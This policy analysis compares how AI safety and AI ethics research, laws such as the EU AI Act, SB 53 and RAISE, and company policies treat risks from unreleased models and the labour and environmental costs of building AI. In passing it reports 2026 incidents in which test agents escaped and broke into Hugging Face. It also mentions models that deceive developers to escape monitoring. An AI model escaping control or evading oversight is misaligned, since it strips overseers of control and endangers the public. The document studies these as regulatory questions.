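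A definition based on these links would also leave out most of the people the two concepts are meant to cover. Residents of southern Memphis and cobalt miners don't work for a contractor with access to a secret model. If a thief stole a model and used it to attack a hospital, the patients would be in just as much danger even if the developer paid all its data workers well.

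## Whether AI safety's own definition covers the costs of production

An inspector can check a contractor's security and working conditions on one visit without deciding which research field either belongs to. Conferences and governments often do have to decide, because they choose papers and experts by field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety ought to be a very broad field. They compare three conceptions of it:

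- On the **safety conception**, research belongs to the field if it aims at "preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment".
- On the **catastrophic conception**, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems.
- On the **engineering conception**, research belongs to the field if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

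Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would accept the safety conception if asked, but often speak and act as if one of the narrower conceptions were true.

| Conception | Process risk | Extractive harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Covered | Covered, as far as it comes from "development" |
| Catastrophic | Covered if the result could be a catastrophe | Mostly left out |
| Engineering | Covers secure networks and test environments, but not philosophical arguments about scheming models | May cover turbine exhaust, but not low pay |

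On the catastrophic conception, AI safety covers the theft of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The break-in at Hugging Face would matter mainly as a warning about later models, and a child's asthma in Memphis wouldn't count.

The engineering conception of safety covers some extractive harms but not others. Cleaning a turbine's exhaust is a standard engineering problem, and safety engineers study the surroundings in which people build a system as well as the system itself. But they can't use methods for finding hazards to decide what wage is fair.

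### What counts as a harm "from" an AI system

Harding and Kirk-Giannini clearly want to include some costs of production. They write that a safety evaluation might assess harms that occurred while a model was in training, such as those to the environment and to data workers. They also include data theft, such as training on artists' work without consent.

Their wording is less clear than their examples. The formal definition refers to harms from a system's "development and deployment", but elsewhere, including in one of their tests for definitions, they write of harms "caused by AI systems". The turbines have to run before the finished model exists, so the developer's decision to build the model causes the exhaust from training, not the model itself. The asthma therefore counts as a harm from development, but not as one caused by an AI system.

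Other fields often use the narrower sense. Food safety, for example, is about whether the chicken will make anyone ill. Injuries to the workers who cut it up may be just as serious, but they come under workplace safety. Process risks fit even this narrow sense, because they depend on what a model can do.

The case for including extractive harm in the field therefore rests mostly on the word "development", and it's unclear how much that word covers. Training a model is development, and labelling its data probably is too, but mining cobalt isn't development in any ordinary sense. Thomas and colleagues could include mines in their map of harms because they were mapping a whole supply chain, which is broader than development.

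If development included everything a developer buys, a road accident involving a lorry full of chips would be an AI safety problem. One sensible limit would count only harms that would shrink noticeably if developers trained fewer or smaller models. That would include the exhaust at Southaven and the trauma of people who label text for chatbots, but very little of the child labour in Congo's cobalt mines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't propose such a limit.

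### Would such a broad field still explain anything?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use two tests to choose between definitions of AI safety. A good definition should explain what unites the research people already regard as AI safety, and it should help to reduce harm.

Their best argument on the first test is that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training data. A field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss this common cause. This is a strong argument against limiting AI safety to catastrophic risks, but it doesn't support including the turbines' exhaust, which has a different cause and wouldn't be reduced by filtering the training data.

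AI safety could be defined more narrowly, as the study of harms that depend on what AI systems do or could do. This definition would keep the connection between hate speech and bombs. It would include biased decisions, escaped agents and stolen models, but leave out exhaust and low wages. It would also explain why evaluations, content filters and attempts to understand a model's inner workings belong together, since they all measure or change what a model does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that no narrower definition could do better than theirs, but the only alternatives they examine in detail are the catastrophic and engineering conceptions.

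They also criticise the catastrophic conception because two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as AI safety research. Their own definition has a similar problem, since two papers could report the same measurements of a gas turbine and only the one written to reduce harm from AI would count.

On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect whom governments listen to. A government that invites only AI safety researchers to a meeting about AI may never hear from an air-quality scientist. That is a good reason to invite the scientist but a weak reason to call her an AI safety researcher, because the government could invite her as an expert on air quality.

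Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the safety conception isn't so broad that it's trivial, because it leaves out a good deal, including work on power and legitimacy, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and hopeful projects such as new forms of political representation. These exclusions show that the field would have limits, but not that the research within it would have much in common beyond its purpose. Medicine is also united mainly by a purpose and is still a useful category, but knowing that a broken leg and depression are both medical problems doesn't tell a doctor how to treat either.

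Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety leaves out questions that matter for comparing the two kinds of harm. The objection that developers impose costs on people without their consent applies to both, but it concerns legitimacy more than the amount of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that AI safety research takes for granted that the outcomes it studies are harmful, so the dispute over whether a badly paid job harms a worker who would otherwise have no job would usually fall outside the field. Under their definition, an AI safety researcher could work on preventing both kinds of harm, but would have to turn to another field to argue about why they are wrong.

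### What the two fields publish

In practice, few papers bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from each field. They took the ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences, and the safety papers from an existing collection and the work of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper one score from 1 to 4 for how directly it discussed the other field's positions and another for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The model did not score 19 papers because their full text was unavailable.

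| | Combines the fields' concerns: low | Combines the fields' concerns: high |
|---|---|---|
| **Discusses the other field: low** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| **Discusses the other field: high** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show that anyone refused. They also say disengaged papers tend to be narrow technical or empirical studies, and someone testing a new statistical method may have no reason to discuss the other field. About 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers referred to the other field but still counted as disengaged.

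The scores are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.48 for discussing the other field and 0.38 for combining concerns. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their scores when they found the reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are less reassuring than they look because people tend to agree more after reading someone else's reasons.

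The hand check covered every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups, but only 100 of the roughly 3,400 disengaged ones. If 1% of the disengaged papers were really bridging papers, there would be about 34 more bridging papers, and a random sample of 100 would miss them all more than a third of the time. The true number could therefore be far from 59, but bridging would still be rare even if it were twice as high.

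#### Where production appears

Labour and environmental effects appeared mainly in the ethics papers, and not often even there. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of risks for each field, and one of them labelled every paper with up to three risks. Some of the labels from the ethics list were:

| Risk | Times used |
|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 |
| Abuse of data workers | 16 |
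| Energy use and carbon footprint | 14 |
| Unsustainable data centre practices | 7 |
| Resource extraction and electronic waste | 2 |

None of the 56 risks on the safety list concerned harm to workers or the environment from building AI. The list also had no category for stolen weights or internal use, although METR and RAND were among the 35 organisations. So extractive harm is a minor topic in AI ethics, and pre-deployment process risk was hardly a distinct topic in AI safety, at least before the break-ins of 2026. The labels come from titles and abstracts alone, and nobody checked them independently, so the study may have missed papers that discuss these subjects only in the main text.

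A closer analysis of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group found labour exploitation in 16% of the confrontational papers (about five) and 2% of the bridging ones (about one). It found environmental harm in 6% and 8%, respectively. Another language model did this coding, again without an independent check, and coding a few papers differently could reverse either comparison.

### Who works with whom

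Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics might cooperate without writing about how their fields relate, so *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined who had written papers together at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers to 6,442 on safety or ethics. Its analysis of authors covered the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers.

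The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving safety authors and 68.2% for those involving ethics authors. The overall share can be higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's share but counts only once overall. For example, if safety authors had 735 collaborations with each other and 265 with ethics authors, a 68.2% share for ethics authors would mean they had about 568 collaborations with each other. Then 1,303 of the 1,568 collaborations, or 83.1%, would be within one field.

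That calculation leaves almost no room for a third group, yet the study classed 51% of these authors as "mixed". It seems either to have left them out of the percentages or to have counted each of them under safety or ethics. If it left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields. But some may have been classed as mixed only because of their vocabulary, since "interpretability" was a safety keyword and "transparency" was an ethics keyword.

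The study also describes the links between safety and ethics as fragile because they depend on a few people, but most of that dependence is a feature of the whole network. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

In a more telling comparison, chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of author pairs with one member from each field, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random, so there is a real gap between the fields. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

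The study can't show whether researchers who study extractive harm cooperate with those who study process risk. Its ethics keywords included "labor rights" and "environmental justice", but nothing about mining, electricity or water. Its instructions to the language model excluded papers about protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats, which could have removed research on how to stop thieves from copying a model. It also measured only joint authorship, but researchers can learn from each other without writing papers together.

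### How experts rate environmental harm and dangerous capabilities

People who assess AI risks already list some costs of production alongside dangerous models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, using categories from the catalogue by Slattery and colleagues. They ran a Delphi study with three rounds from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between.

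Experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if companies and governments took no further precautions, and at 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. The 21.5% estimate was the highest among the five risks they considered most severe.

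The experts' estimate for environmental harm with the same precautions was also 12%. Environmental harm wasn't among the five most severe risks without precautions, or among the risks for which precautions most reduced the chance of catastrophe. The experts may have thought pollution and energy use would be harder to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a higher starting figure also has more room to fall.

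The matching 12% figures don't show that AI experts in general consider the two risks equally likely to end in catastrophe. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different groups gave the two answers. 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities but only 34 in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it, and a few extreme answers shift the average of a small group more than that of a large one.

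The categories also differ from process risk and extractive harm. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm after release, and "environmental harm" includes the effects of running models as well as building them. No category covers data work, and the closest one covers inequality and worse jobs that result from using AI.

The study's scale also makes it hard to compare these forecasts with the harms that ethics researchers have documented. At the lower estimate of 4.4 deaths a year, the Southaven turbines would kill about 22 people in five years, which counts as "substantial" on the scale, two levels below catastrophic. It would take about 45,000 plants like Southaven to kill a million people in that time. The experts may have been thinking of climate change or the financial threshold, so their 12% is weak evidence of how serious ordinary pollution from data centres is.

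## What laws and company policies require before release

The EU's AI Act covers the dangers of advanced models and some of the harms of building them. A company that puts one of the most advanced models on the EU market has to assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks". It also has to document the model's energy consumption, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission first used its power to enforce these rules in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright in the same week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

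The Act requires developers to reduce the danger from what their models can do, but only to record how much energy the models use. It sets no standards for mines or for data workers' pay. The main American state laws on advanced models deal only with dangerous capabilities.

### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, have nearly identical rules on internal use. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and impose their strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

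Such a developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the company protects unreleased weights and how it handles dangers from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws require developers to follow their plans but set no minimum standard for what the plans contain. A company can therefore comply easily by promising little. Publishing a weak plan lets critics object to it but doesn't oblige the company to improve it.

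Developers must review their precautions before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively." It might cover a model that 20 engineers rely on all day, one that 5,000 employees try once a week, or both.

Developers can also change internal models faster than they report on them. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises by 1% a week, and its developer has decided to disclose only single changes of more than 5%. After 13 weeks the score has risen by about 14%, but no single change was large enough to disclose. The next quarterly summary might mention the improvement, but the state would receive only the summary, not the test results behind it.

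New York at least requires large developers to register every two years, so officials know which companies to watch, but not which models each company uses internally. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they can't request these for a model they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where regulators see trial plans before the trials begin.

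Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A short deadline helps only if the event legally counts as an incident. Under California's definition, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that learned a foreign state had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under this part of the law unless it led to such harm. The Hugging Face break-in, which caused no known injuries, might not have counted either. The definition does include a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

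### Can the EU regulate a test?

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. They also agree to protect its weights from insiders and from models that might copy themselves, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

The code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer puts the model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures for a model that stays inside the company.

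The European Commission was still emphasising tests before release in the month of the Hugging Face break-in, when Henna Virkkunen, who leads its work on technology, called them "key to reducing risk" in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

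OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent the companies formal questions, according to Euronews reporting described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

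On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' answers. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, which would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

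#### The research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model is on the market or in service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that this exemption clearly covers the 2026 tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

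Kwon and Casper argued before the incidents that the Act covers much internal use. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for a company's "own use". Under one of the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system in service. A model that writes a company's code every day could therefore fall under the Act even if no customer uses it. However, the same recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

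This argument is more useful against careless internal use than against careless testing, because an agent in a hacking test isn't doing the company's ordinary work. It is weakest for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before they reach the market, as Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out. GPT-5.6 Sol did become a product, so a strict court might apply the Act to it but not to the research model, even though Sol played the smaller part in the attack.

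The official's position also has an odd result. If two developers run equally careless tests, and one's agents break into a company with European customers while the other's break into a purely American one, only the first developer would be accountable to the EU. A third developer whose agents could easily have escaped, but didn't, would face no penalty, because the EU would punish developers only for causing harm, not for creating risk.

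People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading would do more to prevent accidents, since it could apply to a careless developer before anyone got hurt, but it is harder to reconcile with the research exemption.

Lawyers also disagree about when a developer has to report an escape. Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may have reported the Hugging Face break-in without being obliged to. Herbosch (2026) thinks in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident, "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the EU AI Act doesn't make clear how serious an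 incident has to be before it must be reported.

Lawmakers could settle whether a law covers AI development by naming development in its text. Illinois has done so, according to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in American state laws still begin when a developer deploys a model.

### Energy and supply chains

The AI Act requires developers to record a model's energy consumption in technical documents that regulators can request. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing power used. The Act doesn't require them to publish the figure or use less energy. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

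A total for energy use also gives little information about who is harmed. A gigawatt-hour looks the same in the documents whether it comes from a wind farm or from an unfiltered gas turbine that pollutes the air of people living nearby. A separate EU law requires all but the smallest data centres in the EU to report their energy and water use every year, but it doesn't apply to data centres elsewhere, such as in Memphis.

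The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to prevent or end what they find. An AI developer's suppliers include the firms that label its data and the makers of its chips, so the directive could apply to several kinds of extractive harm.

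In December 2025, before any company had to comply, EU lawmakers agreed to weaken the directive. It will apply from July 2029, and only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in annual sales. For a company based outside the EU, the test is whether it sells more than €1.5 billion a year inside the EU. Google and Microsoft easily meet it, but a smaller American developer might not. Lawmakers also dropped an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue, so a miner's or data worker's chance of compensation will depend on national law.

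Even the weakened directive requires more than record-keeping, because a company that finds a serious abuse has to act on it. But it won't help anyone before 2029, when the present generation of data centres will already be running.

### Four tools from other industries

Thomas and colleagues suggest that AI companies adopt four tools that other industries already use to check their supply chains. None of them requires a new law, though all would probably work better with one.

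An **impact assessment** is a study of whom a project might harm, usually made before the project starts. In mining and construction, assessments of social effects have helped companies, rural residents and Indigenous communities work together. A social assessment could give the people of Maconí a say before new data centres compete for their water. Thomas and colleagues found little evidence that anyone has used social assessments for AI's supply chain. Environmental studies of AI have focused much more on energy and carbon than on water, mining and wildlife.

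An assessment can also miss the main problem. Thomas and colleagues cite Facebook's human rights assessment in Myanmar as a warning about applying a familiar method badly to a new technology.

Companies use **sustainability reports and audits** to track their effects from year to year. Such reports are now common, and Google alone published at least 17 in 2021, but they don't always give useful detail. The researcher Henrik Sætra studied Microsoft's reports and found that the company acknowledged problems related to AI but discussed few specific harms. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed way to measure AI's carbon footprint, which made it hard to compare companies' figures.

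In **sustainable investing**, investors can consider a company's environmental and social record when they finance it. This suits the problem of harm in supply chains because investors look at the whole company rather than one product. But conventional sustainable investing considers harm mainly when it affects profits. An investor might worry about the Southaven turbines because the NAACP is suing over them, but ignore equally dirty turbines in a town that can't afford a lawyer. Britain's financial regulator has also warned banks about loans that reward companies for meeting very easy environmental targets.

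**Certification** lets an outside body vouch for a product or company. The Fairtrade label on coffee, for example, means that the farmers who grew it were entitled to a minimum price. In data work, a project called Fairwork scores online labour platforms on how they treat workers. A good score covers only what the certifier examined, so a company that scores well on its treatment of workers could still pollute a river.

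A certification label also works only if buyers see it and care about it. Someone using a chatbot can't choose which firm labelled its data the way a shopper can choose between two bags of coffee. Governments and large companies might have more influence, because they could require certified data work in their contracts with developers.

Before a company can assess or certify its suppliers, it has to know who they are. Intel needed more than four years to understand its network of over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. Fixing one harm can also worsen another. For example, replacing gas turbines with solar power and batteries may increase demand for cobalt.

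Thomas and colleagues accept that companies which benefit from cheap labour or polluting electricity have little reason to make serious use of voluntary tools. They want governments to provide incentives and enforcement. The delay to the due diligence directive matters because the directive would provide some of both.

### What company safety policies leave out

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It lists the threats each policy covers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. None of the listed threats concerns the treatment of data workers, the effects of data centres on people living nearby or the environmental damage from building a model.

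The list doesn't quote the policies in full, so some may mention these subjects briefly. Not all twelve policies are limited to catastrophes. Cohere's and NVIDIA's include unlawful discrimination, which comes from using a model rather than making it.

Developers can deal with pollution and working conditions in other documents, and a safety policy that covered everything might not cover anything well. Still, the promises in safety policies would be a valuable model for those documents. Eleven of the twelve safety policies commit the company to protecting model weights, and eight set conditions under which it would stop developing a model. A developer could similarly promise its neighbours that it won't start training until every turbine has pollution controls.

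### How the two bodies of rules differ

Most of the rules that apply to extractive harm are older laws on air quality, wages and copyright, written without AI in mind. The table compares these laws and the due diligence directive with the newer rules on dangerous models.

| | Rules on process risk | Rules on extractive harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a set amount of computing; putting a model on the market | Emissions from a site; employing someone; copying a work; company size |
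| Evidence | Mostly the developer's own forecasts, tests and summaries | Measured pollution, pay records, medical diagnoses, copied files |
| Remedy | Fines; orders to reduce a risk or withdraw a model | Back pay, damages, fines, pollution controls |
| Who can complain | Anyone can alert officials, but usually only officials can enforce the rules | Injured people, and groups that represent them, can often sue |

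Outsiders can check some of these harms more easily than others. Scientists used satellites to measure the pollution at Southaven without asking xAI, but satellites can't show what an unreleased model can do. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders criticises the most demanding parts of the AI Act for relying on what developers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to learn to check those claims. Data work falls in between, because workers know what they earn but may not know which developer they are working for.

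The public's right to complain or sue also varies. In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The EU's AI Office has opened one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. By contrast, the NAACP sued xAI itself, even though Mississippi's regulator saw nothing wrong.

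Victims of a process risk can sue under ordinary law after they have been harmed. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. But exposure to a risk rarely gives anyone grounds to sue, so a hospital patient threatened by a badly guarded model depends on officials who can act before harm occurs.

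### Three tools that might serve both

Disclosure before a model is built could help with both kinds of harm, partly because the amount of computing a developer plans to use is a rough guide to both how capable the model will be and how much electricity its training will need.

A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California and New York, would take about 69 million chip-hours and 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. That is roughly the electricity 9,000 American homes use in a year. If a company announced the size of the run in advance, safety officials could prepare for a powerful model and the local community could ask where the power would come from.

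Timing matters for both kinds of harm, because residents have much more influence over a data center's turbines before they arrive, and the strongest protections for model weights have to be designed into the building. The size of a training run alone isn't enough to judge either risk, because it doesn't show how dirty the power is or how well the company guards its weights.

Different people also need different details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends giving the public broad summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. That makes sense for a model's hacking skills or a company's defences, but little sense for exhaust, because residents need the exact figures and a thief gains almost nothing from them. The paper's proposed disclosures include the share of computing that goes to internal models, but not the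 source of the electricity or the pay of the people who prepared the data. A form covering both kinds of harm would need a public part and a confidential part, and the two kinds would mostly go in different parts.

**Incident reporting** is a poorer fit because most extractive harm comes from routine operations. Neither unpaid waiting time nor the estimated deaths from the Southaven turbines would trigger a report within 72 hours.

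Incident reports have a similar weakness for dangerous models because, as Kwon and Casper observe, they reveal failures but not the routine operations that came before them. Regular reports would serve both purposes better. A developer that already sends California a summary of its internal risks every three months could publish its emissions and its contractors' pay on the same schedule. Separate incident reports would still be useful in emergencies and in cases such as the Mercor breach, where one report could warn both the affected workers and any developer whose secrets had leaked.

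**Whistleblower protection** is the most promising of the three, because insiders often know about both kinds of harm long before outsiders do. California's law is too narrow, because it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not protect a contractor who labels data or an electrician who knew that a turbine's pollution controls were switched off. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

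The EU comes closer to a common rule because its general whistleblower directive covers breaches of environmental and privacy law and, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and suppliers' workers as well as employees. It could therefore protect both an engineer who reports an insecure model and a technician who reports illegal pollution.

The directive would do much less for a data worker who complains about low pay, because it protects people who report certain breaches of EU law, and a low wage in Kenya usually isn't one. A rule that protected anyone who reported serious harm from making a model, whether or not the harm was illegal, would help her more. Companies would reasonably ask how serious the harm had to be, and lawmakers would have to set separate thresholds for a traumatised worker and an insecure model.
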